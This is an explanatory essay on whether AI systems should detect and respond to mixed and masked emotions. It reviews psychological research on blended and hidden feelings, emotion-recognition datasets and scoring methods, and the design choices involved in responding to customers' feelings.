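# Should AI Detect and Respond to Mixed and Masked Emotions?

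## What mixed and masked emotions are, and what is being asked of AI

People often feel two things at once, and they often show less than they feel. Suppose a woman asks an airline's chatbot how to correct the name on her ticket. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to generate language. It gives her a wrong answer. She explains the problem again and gets a second wrong answer, then a third. She writes, "No worries, I'll sort it out myself."

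Taken literally, the message means that nothing is wrong. Many human agents would suspect, perhaps mistakenly, that she is annoyed, and some would apologise or find a colleague. Affective computing, the field that combines sensors, machine learning and psychology to automate such guesses, is more than three decades old. It raises three separate questions: whether AI systems can detect feelings like hers, whether they respond well when they do, and whether they should try.

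### Feelings that conflict

Psychologists don't agree on one theory of emotion. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) distinguish the main families of theories in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*. Basic-emotion theorists hold that there are a few biological kinds of emotion, such as anger, fear and disgust, each with a characteristic facial expression. Constructionists think the brain interprets bodily feeling through learned concepts, so the same racing heart is anxiety in one setting and excitement in another. They deny that emotions come in fixed kinds. Appraisal theorists explain emotions by how a person judges events against her goals. On their view, the airline customer's annoyance would depend on her seeing the third wrong answer as an obstacle to something she wants.

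A simpler description of emotion is enough for most purposes. *Eliciting mixed emotions* (Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, 2015) describes emotions as fairly brief responses to something specific, and moods as more diffuse. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal (or activation) is how stirred up the person is. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger usually comes with more arousal.

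A mixed emotion consists of two or more emotions felt in the same period. Berrios and colleagues reserve the term for pairs of opposite valence, most often happiness and sadness, and call any combination a blend. Whether people can feel happy and sad at the same moment has long been disputed, though hardly anyone doubts that they can feel anxious and afraid together. *Not all Blends are Equal* (Lachmann, Israelsson and colleagues, 2026), which used films of actors, treats "blended", "compound" and "mixed" as synonyms. It helps to use "mixed" for what a person feels and "blended" for what a face or voice expresses, because an actor can produce a blended expression without feeling either emotion.

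A person is ambivalent when the same thing pulls them in two directions, like a smoker who both wants and doesn't want to quit. Someone who is happy about a new job and sad about leaving her city has mixed emotions, but about two different things. In *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) distinguish ambivalence from neutrality, where a person has no strong evaluations either way, and from ambiguity, where a person has too little information to form a view.

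### Feelings that people cover

Every social group has display rules, which are norms about which feelings a person may show, where and how strongly. Children learn them early. Under such rules a guest smiles at a disappointing present and a customer stays civil with whoever answers. Suppression means holding back the outward signs of a feeling, and may leave nothing but a blank face. Masking means covering a feeling with a different or neutral expression, such as a smile over anger. (In research on autism the word has a wider use, for concealing one's natural manner altogether.)

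*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FACET, a 480-item test with separate items for apparent emotion, which a speaker expresses openly, and hidden emotion, which differs from what the speaker's words literally say. In one hidden-emotion item, a wife discovers that her husband deletes his chats with a former girlfriend, and he brushes off her questions. She remarks on how happily he and the former girlfriend are chatting and offers to keep out of the way. The answer key lists her emotion as dissatisfaction or anger.

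That reading is reasonable, but the wife is hardly hiding her anger, since she surely means her husband to hear it. FACET's hidden items include sarcasm, passive aggression, and face-saving politeness. Only the politeness resembles the airline chat, where the customer may prefer that nobody notices her feelings. An AI that is good at catching sarcasm may not be good at detecting what the customer feels. Replying to sarcasm is justified because the speaker wants to be understood, but that reason does not apply when someone is trying to keep a feeling to herself.

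Her message also fits several states of mind. She may be furious but masking it with politeness. She may be only slightly put out, in which case her mild words are accurate. Or she may have mixed feelings, annoyed with the chatbot but relieved to take over a job she trusts herself to do. A masked feeling differs from its expression in kind or strength, while a mixed feeling has two parts, and the words may show both, one or neither. One line of text is rarely enough to tell which she feels, but her earlier messages, her usual way of writing or what she says when asked might help.

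### One label, or one point on a scale

Computer scientists usually represent emotion in one of two formats. In the category format, the system chooses a label from a short list, such as happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted or neutral. In the dimensional format, it places the person at a point on scales of valence and arousal, sometimes with a third scale for dominance, or how much in control the person feels.

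A father at his daughter's wedding may be glad and sad at once. A system that can give only one label must drop one of these feelings. Often the loss happens earlier, when researchers prepare the system's training examples. Several raters label each example and researchers keep the majority label, so two votes for "happy" and one for "sad" become "happy". In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, Larsen, Das and Clemmensen (2026) looked at IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted conversations with three raters per utterance. The raters agreed fully on only about 20% of utterances, and nearly 25% had no clear majority label.

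Larsen and colleagues argue that disagreement among raters is a signal worth modelling, and they group its sources under the term "emotional ambiguity". The term covers both speakers who felt two emotions and speakers who felt one but showed little of it. A system that learns only the spread of raters' votes cannot tell these two cases apart.

They also recommend continuous dimensions over categories. That change alone does not help with mixed feelings, because a single valence scale treats pleasant and unpleasant as opposite ends of one line. If the father is equally glad and sad, he scores in the middle, as a bored guest would. Stapels and Eyssel showed this with 45 people, most of them students, who rated robots and staplers from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). Robots averaged 5.89 and staplers 5.80, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet when the same people rated how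 conflicted, indecisive and mixed they felt, robots averaged 5.70 and staplers 2.99. Arousal also differed, averaging 6.24 for robots and 3.53 for staplers, so adding a second scale recovers some of the lost information. It does not recover all of it, because someone who was simply alert would also show neutral valence and high arousal.

The remedy in attitude research is to ask about the positive and the negative side separately. With P for the positive rating and N for the negative one, the usual index of ambivalence is

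(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average strength of the two evaluations, and the second subtracts the gap between them. On a nine-point scale, a person whose ratings are 8 and 8 scores 8, one whose ratings are 2 and 2 scores 2, and one whose ratings are 8 and 2 scores −1. A single scale would place the first two people at the same midpoint, but the index gives them different scores.

A high index shows only that someone holds both evaluations. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* (Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues, 2024) calls this potential ambivalence and distinguishes it from felt ambivalence, the conflict a person experiences when both evaluations come to mind together. A smoker may hold both evaluations of smoking for years but feel torn only occasionally. If an assistant brings up his reasons to quit, it may cause the felt ambivalence it then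 detects.

Categories can also capture mixed emotions if more than one is allowed at a time. Lachmann and colleagues recorded 58 actors expressing ten pairs of emotions, each in three versions: an equal mix, mainly the first emotion, and mainly the second. A label such as "mainly happiness, with a tinge of sadness" would describe how many fathers feel at a daughter's wedding. Such labels are still uncommon in the field.

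### Where the right answer comes from

Any test of emotion recognition needs an answer key. A self-report label comes from the person who had the feeling, and an observer label comes from other people who read, watched or listened. A third kind comes from the researcher, who stages or describes a situation that should produce a certain feeling, or instructs an actor to express one, and takes that feeling as the answer. In one FACET item, a fictional young woman walks in on her brother's friends laughing at a video of her childhood "princess show". Experts settled on shame or embarrassment, but there is no self-report to check their answer against.

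The three kinds of label should roughly agree when people express what they feel, but by definition they differ when someone successfully masks a feeling, because observers record the mask. A system trained on observer labels therefore learns to report masks, and scoring it against those labels counts this as correct.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) provides the closest evidence to the airline chat. In the study, 179 participants played customers in written chats with what they thought was an automated agent. Human operators wrote the replies and were deliberately unhelpful in some conversations. Afterwards, participants labelled their own messages from their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.61 among the annotators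 and averaged 0.21 between the annotators and the participants.

Gratitude shows how the two figures can differ so much. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it (0.96), probably because "thank you" is easy to spot. But in 56% of the cases where the writer or the annotator marked gratitude, only the annotator did. People write "thank you" without feeling thankful, and the same may be true of "no worries". Annotators agreed much less on annoyance (0.31). Messages whose writers reported annoyance overlapped almost as much with those annotators called neutral (11.7%) as with those they called annoyed (15.4%). The writers were playing customers, with no real money or flight at stake, so the exact figures may not hold for real complaints.

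Self-report has its own weaknesses, and one is that its timing matters. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) compared two collections of recorded speech. In the first, speakers rated themselves right after a monologue, and their ratings agreed weakly with observers' on valence (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement) and not at all on arousal. In the second, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreement was 0.78 on valence and 0.56 on arousal. The researchers attribute the difference to timing, since the first group rated what they felt in the moment and the second rated their feelings in retrospect. But the second collection was also acted, which could explain some of the difference.

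The wording of the question also matters. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts labeled by their writers, who were instructed to select the emotions expressed in the post. Someone who had hidden a bad week behind a cheerful post could honestly answer "joy". Even when a writer does report a hidden feeling, the post may contain no trace of it, so a system that fails to detect it has not necessarily overlooked anything.

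### How tests keep score

Suppose 10 of 100 customer messages come from people hiding annoyance, and a system flags 20 messages, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 30%. Its recall, the share of annoyed customers it finds, is 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all 100 messages it classifies correctly, is 82%. A system that never flagged anyone would reach 90% accuracy and find nobody, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a system detects rare states. Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single number, F1, which is low whenever either is low.

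Chance level is the score expected from random guessing. With FACET's list of 62 emotions, guessing one answer at random succeeds about 1.6% of the time. Always choosing the most common label is a tougher baseline, because in the customer chats studied by Labat and colleagues, "neutral" alone fitted 49% of messages. For mixed emotions, Lv and colleagues and Lachmann and colleagues both require an exact match, so answering "sad" for someone who is happy and sad earns nothing, the same as answering "disgusted".

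Cohen's kappa, which is closely related to alpha, measures agreement between two raters after correcting for chance. If each rater marks 10 of 100 messages as annoyed, they would agree on about 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.86.

### Four decisions, and a further claim

Asking whether AI should "respond to emotion" bundles together at least four decisions that a designer can take separately.

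| Decision | In the airline chat | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a sign | Three failed answers, then a customer who stops asking for help | The system misses the sign, or takes ordinary politeness for one |
| Infer a feeling | The system classifies her as annoyed and hiding it | She is only slightly put out, or relieved, or indifferent |
| Adapt silently | It drops the cheerful tone, admits that it does not know and offers a human agent | She cannot correct a guess that she never hears about |
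| Mention it | It writes that she seems frustrated | A wrong remark irritates her; a right one exposes what she chose to cover |

A chatbot can act on what it notices without inferring how the customer feels. An airline could offer her a human agent after three failed answers whatever her mood, and that rule might give her much of what she needs. A company could also infer that she is annoyed, store that inference and leave the reply unchanged. The chatbot can apologise for three wrong answers, which are on record, without mentioning her feelings. Anyone arguing for emotion recognition therefore has to show what the inference adds to the facts of the conversation.

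None of these decisions requires the machine to feel anything. Parks and colleagues set consciousness aside and describe emotional intelligence in AI by function, as sensing emotional cues, explaining them, responding suitably and adapting over time. Some critics argue that even a system that did all of this well would lack something, because "recognising is not relating". Relating to someone, in this sense, means treating her feelings as placing an obligation on you, within a lasting relationship. If the customer said the same words to her sister, the sister might feel bound to ring her that evening and ask how it went. The critics say a machine can name the feeling correctly and answer it well without being bound to her in this way. Scores on a recognition test therefore can't settle whether they are right.

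## Psychological studies of mixed and hidden feelings in people

Psychologists were arguing about whether mixed feelings exist long before anyone tried to detect them by machine. In an early experiment that Berrios and colleagues describe, Kellogg quickly alternated pleasant and unpleasant pictures, such as a cat and a surgical operation, and viewers reported mixed feelings. His critic Young thought they had made a "meaning error": they knew that what they saw had good and bad sides, and they described that knowledge as if it were a feeling. The objection still matters because someone who tells a chatbot that her farewell party was "bittersweet" may be describing the party rather than her feelings.

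### Whether happiness and sadness can occur together

James Russell's circumplex model places every momentary feeling at one point in a circle, with pleasantness on the horizontal axis and activation on the vertical. Happiness and sadness lie on opposite sides, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. In this model, anyone who reports both must be switching between them or answering imprecisely. John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson's evaluative space model has separate scales for pleasant and unpleasant feeling. One may rise as the other falls, one may change while the other stays the same, or both may rise together.

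Their model allows everything that Russell's does, so ordinary days can't show which is right. Under either model, a student who is happy on a typical day probably isn't sad. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, therefore studied occasions that might produce both feelings. They surveyed people who had just watched the tragicomic film *Life Is Beautiful*, students moving out of their dormitories, and students on graduation day. After the graduation ceremony, they asked each student whether they felt happy and, if so, how happy on a six-point scale, then asked the same about sadness. Many people reported both feelings on these occasions, whereas most reported only one in typical situations.

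Separate questions about happiness and sadness let people report both, which a single scale would rule out. But a student who swung from pride to sorrow and back during the ceremony would also say yes to both, without feeling both at once. Asking about happiness and then about sadness may also prompt people to report sadness.

In *Further evidence for mixed emotions*, Larsen and McGraw (2011) tested whether people report mixed feelings only because they switch between good and bad feelings, or because the questions suggest mixed feelings to them. To test for switching, they had viewers hold down one button whenever they felt good and another whenever they felt bad during a film clip. Viewers held both buttons down at once for longer during a bittersweet clip than during a control clip. To avoid suggesting an answer, the researchers let other viewers describe their feelings in their own words,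 and mixed feelings were still more common after the bittersweet clip. Both results held among people who had previously believed that nobody can be happy and sad at once.

Russell's defenders can still argue that people alternate between feelings faster than they can move their fingers. But if the alternation is that fast, the two sides differ little, because in Cacioppo and Berntson's model rapid alternation is one way to produce a mixed feeling, provided the first feeling has not faded when the second begins.

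The measured strength of mixed emotions depends on how researchers ask about them. Across 63 experiments designed to produce mixed emotions, Berrios and colleagues found an average effect of 0.77 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. The effect was smaller in studies that used the lower of two separate ratings (someone who rates happiness 4 and sadness 2 scores 2) and larger in studies that asked people directly about mixed feelings. Some people may call their feelings mixed even when one of the two is faint.

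Mixed feelings also seem to be fairly uncommon. Larsen and McGraw themselves concluded that people do not often feel happy and sad together, and in one diary-style count cited by Berrios and colleagues, people felt both on almost 14% of occasions. A system that rates emotion on a single scale from negative to positive would therefore do reasonably well on most days, but it would do badly at events where mixed feelings are more likely, such as weddings, graduations and funerals.

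### Looking for mixed feelings in the brain

If people only switch between positive and negative feelings, their brain activity should switch too. In *Mixed emotions*, Vaccaro describes a test of this idea that his group published in 2024. Twenty-seven people lay in a brain scanner and watched an animated short about a girl who wants to become an astronaut and her supportive father, who dies. They then watched it again outside the scanner and marked when they had felt positive, negative or mixed emotions. The researchers asked whether brain activity kept a steady pattern during the mixed stretches, and whether that pattern differed from the patterns during the positive and negative stretches.

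The insula, which connects deeper parts of the brain with the cortex, had consistent patterns for positive and for negative feelings but none for mixed ones. The anterior cingulate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had consistent patterns for all three. Vaccaro concludes that good and bad feelings are mutually exclusive in some regions but combined in others, so a person can truly feel both at once.

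The evidence for this conclusion is limited to 27 people and one film, and The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, noted that the result still needed replication. The viewers marked their feelings on a second viewing, when they already knew that the father would die. The anterior cingulate also helps to process conflict and uncertainty, so its steady pattern might reflect the effort of making sense of a sad and hopeful story, which would be Young's objection again. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow over seconds, which is too slow to rule out faster switching. The study is still evidence against slow swings between the two feelings as the whole explanation.

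*Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* summarises a meta-analysis of other imaging studies that tested three possibilities: one brain system tracking a single scale, two independent systems, and a flexible set of regions that respond to both pleasant and unpleasant things. The data clearly favoured the third, although arousal may explain some of the overlap. The behavioural evidence is still enough reason for engineers to use separate positive and negative scores. A single score can represent only people whose positive feelings fall as their negative feelings rise, whereas two scores can also represent people who feel both at once.

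People with mixed feelings may also be less sure what they feel, which is a harder problem for the engineer. Vaccaro, Shakthivel and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions*, showed bittersweet clips to 140 students. After each clip, the students first rated how certain they were of how it had made them feel, from 0% to 100%, and then rated their positive and negative feelings from 1 to 5. In the simplest statistical model, a viewer with ratings of 5 and 1 would be about 85% certain, and one with ratings of 5 and 5 about 69%. In a second model, built on the ambivalence index from attitude research, mixedness also predicted lower certainty. But stronger feelings predicted higher certainty, and this effect was large enough that the viewer with two 5s would be no less certain than the other.

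The researchers found the link between mixed feelings and uncertainty again in a preregistered study of 311 people. Their first study had also suggested that emotional intelligence weakens the link, but that result did not replicate. Because of this link, self-report, the best available measure of hidden feelings, may be somewhat less reliable for mixed ones. A test could ask people how sure they are of their answers and give less weight to the ones they doubt.

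### How much a face gives away

In 2005, emotion-recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The example appears in *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), a Northeastern Global News article about new work by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading constructionist psychologist. The scores could describe a mixed emotion, but they could equally reflect uncertainty about which single label fits, and there is no self-report from the sitter to check them against.

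Researchers have long disputed whether emotions fall into fixed categories, each with a characteristic facial expression. Scientists had hoped that machine learning would settle the question. In a 2026 analysis, Barrett and her colleagues argue that it hasn't, and that sorting feelings into such categories loses information.

Barrett often cites a figure that people scowl in only about 35% of the episodes in which they are angry. If that is right, a system that detects anger by looking for scowls has a recall of at most about 35%, even if it detects every scowl. Its precision also depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 35 of them. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 900 moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, she scowls 45 times when she isn't angry, so fewer than half of her 80 scowls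 occur when she is angry.

Basic-emotion theorists have several replies. Paul Ekman always held that display rules lead people to hide or alter their expressions, so he would not expect people to scowl every time they are angry. The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that each refutes a position the other doesn't hold. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) also finds less conflict than the debate suggests, because basic-emotion theorists mostly explain how emotions evolved and constructionists mostly explain what causes a particular episode. Some of Ekman's successors have abandoned the list of six facial expressions. Cowen and Keltner describe a much larger set of expressions, in which anger blends gradually into disgust, and they include the voice and other channels.

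Display rules are a reasonable explanation for mismatches between faces and feelings, but they can't be the whole explanation. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) used photographs of professional actors posing in response to detailed written scenarios. The actors were trying to show the emotion, so they had no reason to hide it. Yet of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had a facial configuration that was at least moderately reliable and specific.

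Photographs leave out movement, which observers also use. *Spatiotemporal dynamics and substates underlie emotional signalling in facial movements* (2026) reduced filmed expressions to moving points of light and showed them to 45 observers. A few features of how the points moved predicted with more than 60% accuracy whether an observer would see anger, happiness or sadness. That figure measures how well movement predicts what observers see in a face, not how often they are right. The people filmed, too, were expressing emotions on request.

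People may also see less in faces than multiple-choice tests suggest. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) reviews fieldwork in which researchers let members of indigenous communities describe faces in their own words. The descriptions matched those from other cultures only on how pleasant and how aroused the face looked. This is often enough to pick the "right" word from a short list, because the list may contain only one unpleasant, highly aroused emotion. The paper leaves open whether sensitive cameras could pick up facial patterns that the naked eye misses. If they could, machines might eventually read faces better than people do, but researchers would still need the person's own report or other independent evidence to establish that a pattern tracks what she feels.

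For practical purposes, Barrett's side has the stronger argument, because the reason a face stays blank makes little difference to a system that can observe only the face, even though it matters a great deal to a theory of emotion.

### How observers simplify mixed expressions

Most people who look at a mixed expression settle on one emotion. Hess (2025) reviews studies of this in *Mixed Emotions in Emotion Communication*. Many of them are from her own laboratory and still unpublished, so the details may change.

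In one study her group joined half of a happy face to half of a sad one and asked people to rate the result on a scale from sad to happy. Most ratings fell on either side of the middle, and they depended on which emotion appeared on the left of the picture. People who had judged the face happy smiled slightly themselves, and those who had judged it sad looked sad. The single scale may have led people to choose a side, since it gave them no way to rate the face as both strongly happy and strongly sad.

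In another study, the researchers blended sad and angry photographs of the same person in different proportions. Viewers rated each emotion separately, using emotion profiles. They saw faces with up to 40% anger as mainly sad, and faces with 60% or 70% anger as about equally sad and angry. Only a face with no sadness in it looked mainly angry. Hess suggests that people may take anger less seriously when sadness comes with it. In a conversation, a listener might therefore hear a tearful complaint as a plea for comfort and overlook the complaint.

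Hess and her colleagues combined the upper half of a sad face with the lower half of an angry one, or the reverse, and let viewers choose only one label. Viewers usually named one of the two emotions, most often the one shown around the eyes, but in about 30% of cases they chose something else, such as disgust or surprise. Wrinkles also make expressions harder to read. Viewers saw more negative feeling in happy faces that looked old than in the same expressions on young ones.

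Observers also liked people less and felt less close to them the more mixed their expressions seemed. Hess argues that this is because mixed expressions take more effort to interpret and have few names in English or German. A system that learns from observers' labels will probably simplify expressions in the same way observers do.

People also infer feelings from the situation. Hess gives the example of someone who receives brown socks for his birthday and smiles. An observer who knows about the socks will find disappointment more plausible than delight, despite the smile, and can rule out fear and awe. A good agent would interpret the airline customer's "no worries" the same way, starting from the three wrong answers. But some people like brown socks, and an observer who relies on the situation alone will attribute the same feelings to everyone in it.

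### What therapists miss

Psychotherapists miss much of what their clients hold back, even though they have training, can see and hear the client, and often meet weekly for months. *Beneath the Surface of Long-Term Therapy* (Hill, Thompson and colleagues, 1993) compared the private reports of 26 clients and their therapists. About 65% of the clients had left something unsaid in the session, most often something negative, and 27% of the therapists guessed correctly what it was. In an earlier study of brief therapy, Regan and Hill (1992) found that therapists were aware of 17% of the things their clients had left unsaid.

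Both studies are small and more than thirty years old, and what clients leave unsaid includes thoughts and facts as well as feelings. The task was also hard, because a therapist who sensed that a client was unhappy with the session could still guess the wrong reason. Therapists might score better if asked only whether a client was holding something back. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that caring, attentive people will usually recognize masked feelings.

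Studies of ordinary conversation have found similar results. In a method William Ickes developed, researchers film two people talking. One person then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other watches it with the same stops and guesses what she wrote. In Ickes's summaries, strangers score roughly 20% of the possible points, and close friends and couples score 30 to 35%. Most of those thoughts and feelings were unspoken, but nobody was trying to conceal them.

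### What hiding a feeling does

Hiding an emotion also affects the person who hides it. In *Hiding Feelings* (1997), Gross and Levenson showed sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 women and asked half of them to behave so that someone watching would not know they were feeling anything. These women showed less emotion than the others. They reported just as much sadness but less amusement. They also showed more signs of cardiovascular stress during the sad and amusing films, but not during the neutral one, so the strain seems to come from holding an emotion in rather than from keeping a straight face.

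Hiding emotions may also strain the other person in the conversation. Butler and colleagues (2003), in *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression*, had pairs of women who did not know each other discuss an upsetting topic. In the first of two experiments, they privately asked one woman in some pairs to hide her emotions, and one woman in others to think about the topic in a way that would make her less emotional. The rest behaved naturally. Hiding emotions disrupted the conversation and raised the partner's blood pressure, but rethinking the topic did neither. In the second experiment, hiding emotions raised both women's blood pressure, weakened their rapport and made them less inclined to become friends.

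The comparison with rethinking suggests that partners were not just reacting to a calm companion. Something about the concealment itself interfered with the conversation, perhaps because a woman busy controlling her face responds less to what she hears. The experiments do not show that partners knew what she was hiding, or even knew that she was hiding something.

These experiments do not establish that an AI should help people stop masking. The women hid their feelings in front of a stranger because a researcher told them to, and many had nothing to gain by it. A customer who stays polite to finish a chat sooner has her own reasons, and whether anyone should probe them is a separate question. Any effect on a conversation partner's blood pressure would not apply to a chatbot. The burden on the person masking might carry over, but typing "no worries" takes much less effort than keeping a straight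 face through a sad film, and these experiments did not test that kind of masking.

### A fair human baseline

Engineers often compare a system with "human performance", which may refer to many different measures. Agreement among observers is the wrong standard for masked feelings, because observers can all agree on the emotion a person displays and miss the one being hidden. The therapists' 27% is also a poor general target, because they were making open-ended guesses about a whole session. A program that picks from six labels after every message has an easier task.

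A fair test for the airline chat would give human agents the same information as the system: the transcript and any earlier messages from the customer that the system can see, but no voice or face. Afterwards, customers would privately rate how pleased and how annoyed they had been, on separate scales, and how sure they were. The agents and the system would rate each customer on the same two scales or answer "can't tell". The researchers would then count how often the agents and the system each detected hidden annoyance, and how often each mistook a contented customer for an annoyed one. The test should include real complaints, since actors and volunteers have less reason to hide their feelings.

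Testing more than one kind of person would also help. An experienced agent is the right comparison if the airline plans to replace its agents, and the customer's sister is the right one if a company advertises a companion that knows its users well. Both can normally ask the customer how she feels and see how she answers, which a transcript test prevents. A second round could let the agents and the system each ask the customer one question before deciding. There is little reason to infer annoyance if a plain question finds most of what inference finds, with fewer mistakes.

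## Recognition tests on faces and video

Researchers often train emotion-recognition systems on videos of people acting, because actors can produce an emotion on request. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, compared acted frustration with real frustration. In the acted experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating experience to an on-screen character that encouraged them to show their frustration. In the real one, 27 graduate students thought they were testing a web form.

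### Smiling at a hopeless web form

The researchers designed the form to annoy people. It showed a large timer in the middle of the screen and a made-up claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The form sent students back because of the date format, then because they had written too little about themselves. It then gave them the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and rejected every answer. Finally, it asked the students to look into the camera and explain why they had been slower than most people.

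About 90% of the students smiled while they were frustrated, and they later reported considerable frustration. About 90% of the employees who acted frustration did not smile. The groups were small and had different occupations, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The students were alone in the room, so they had nobody to be polite to. Hoque and colleagues suggest that they smiled for an imagined listener, or to cope. Some may also have found the impossible puzzles funny. If so, their smiles expressed amusement as part of a mixed feeling and weren't masking anything. Viewers can't tell from a video of the face which explanation is right.

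The researchers trained five standard classifiers to sort clips into frustrated, delighted and neutral, using the face and the voice. The best result was 88% on acted clips but only 48% on natural ones, where always answering "neutral" would have scored 38%. The classifiers tested on natural clips had also been trained on natural clips. One trained on the employees and tested on the students would probably do worse, because it would have learned that frustrated people don't smile.

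Those classifiers averaged each person's expression over the whole clip, which discarded the timing. For a second test, the researchers used 34 silent clips of smiles, 20 from students filling in the form and 14 from students watching a video of a laughing baby. Software scored the smile's strength in every frame. A classifier then used second-by-second measurements, such as how fast the smile was growing and how close it was to its peak. Some delighted smiles grew gradually, whereas some students began their complaint about the form with a big social smile that soon faded.

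With timing included, the best classifier was right 92% of the time and identified every frustrated smile. Ten people who watched the same clips averaged 69%, recognising 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones, where chance would be 50%. This is one of the few results in which a machine clearly beat people at recognising the emotion behind a smile.

The result is also fragile because there were few clips and the researchers held out only one at a time, so the classifier may have trained on another smile from the same student. Delighted smiles also lasted almost twice as long on average (13.8 seconds against 7.5), and the best classifier's input reflected their length. People may smile for longer while watching a funny video than while filling in a form. If so, the classifier partly learned to tell watching from typing, and it might fail on a customer who smiles through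 a long, irritating video call.

The comparison between acted and natural clips is more reliable, and it matters for every dataset of actors. An actor told to act frustrated tries to make the feeling visible, while someone who is masking a feeling tries to hide it. Acted clips therefore leave out the cases that a detector of masked feelings needs to learn from.

### Two emotions in one face

Actors are still useful for studying blends, because the researcher knows which combination they were trying to express. Lachmann and colleagues filmed 58 actors for a dataset called BLEMORE, which has 1,390 clips of single emotions or a neutral state and 1,660 clips of blends. The actors used their faces, bodies and wordless sounds such as laughter and groans. The researchers asked them to avoid obvious stereotypes and to recall a time when they had felt the combination.

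BLEMORE has two scores. Presence accuracy is the share of clips for which a system identifies exactly the right emotion or pair of emotions. Salience accuracy applies only to blends, and also requires the system to determine which emotion dominates, if either does. For example, if an actor shows mainly happiness with some sadness, "happiness" alone is wrong on both scores, "happiness and sadness in equal parts" is correct only for presence, and "mainly happiness, some sadness" is correct on both.

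There are 16 possible answers for presence (five emotions, neutral and ten pairs), so random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. Always naming the most common single emotion does slightly better, at 7.4%. Salience has 30 possible answers, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

On 15 actors the systems had never seen, the best presence score was 33% of clips and the best salience score was 18% of blends. Both are more than four times the trivial scores, but even the best systems were wrong most of the time. Combining picture and sound gave the best presence score, though sound alone reached 31% and picture alone 29%.

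In a test with recordings of 18 of the actors, human judges correctly named both emotions in 43% of blends. Their score isn't strictly comparable with the systems' 33%, which includes single emotions, but it suggests that many of these blends are hard for anyone to name exactly.

Some of the difficulty comes from the threshold used to turn a system's output into an answer. Most of the systems divide 100% among the six options, and those above the threshold count as present. If a system gives 70% to happiness and 25% to sadness, a 20% threshold produces a blend and a 30% threshold produces only happiness. One video system scored 29% on presence but only 5% on salience, and the researchers suspect that a high threshold made it predict few blends. A company that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms may therefore end up with a system that detects only single emotions.

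The labels also contribute to the low salience scores. "70/30" was shorthand for making one emotion less prominent, and nobody checked the proportions in every clip. When a system classifies a 70/30 clip as an equal blend, the actor, not the system, may have got the balance wrong. Even a perfect score would show only that a system can tell what actors mean to express.

### Looking for ambivalence

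*BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) presents videos of people talking about their own lives, which come closer to ordinary feeling. BAH stands for Behavioural Ambivalence/Hesitancy. The researchers wanted online health programmes to notice when someone is torn about a change such as quitting smoking, as a counsellor would before drawing out the person's own reasons for changing.

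The team recruited 300 adults from nine Canadian provinces through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants answered questions from an animated figure at home, in front of their own cameras. The team had written each of the seven questions to draw out a different response: neutral, positive, negative, ambivalent, willing, resistant or hesitant. The question for ambivalence asked about something they enjoyed but wished they would stop doing, or something they didn't do but wished they did. The one for hesitancy asked about something they had been putting off. Participants didn't know which response the researchers expected, and they could skip questions. The team collected 1,427 videos, averaging 27 seconds and totalling 10.6 hours.

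Three trained experts then divided the videos among themselves. They watched each video once without taking notes, watched it again to mark where ambivalence or hesitancy began and ended, and then recorded the cues. A codebook listed cues in the face, body, voice and words, such as a shift of gaze, a shake of the head, a pause or an "I want to, but". It also listed contradictions between channels, such as saying yes while shaking one's head. When unsure, the experts could watch the person's other videos to learn how they normally behave.

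Ambivalence or hesitancy appeared in 778 videos, in 1,504 segments that averaged 4.29 seconds and made up about 17% of the total running time. A system that averages a person's expression over a whole video can easily miss a sign that brief.

Ambivalence and hesitancy share one label because the team found that they look alike in practice, so a "yes" doesn't distinguish between them. Someone may hesitate to change her diet because she is torn or because she doesn't yet know enough to decide, and a health programme would need to respond differently in each case. Pauses in ordinary speech also complicate recognition. The codebook excludes hesitation over how to answer a question, but people also pause to plan a sentence or to keep their turn, as Gu, Luo and Guo (2026) point out in *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention*.

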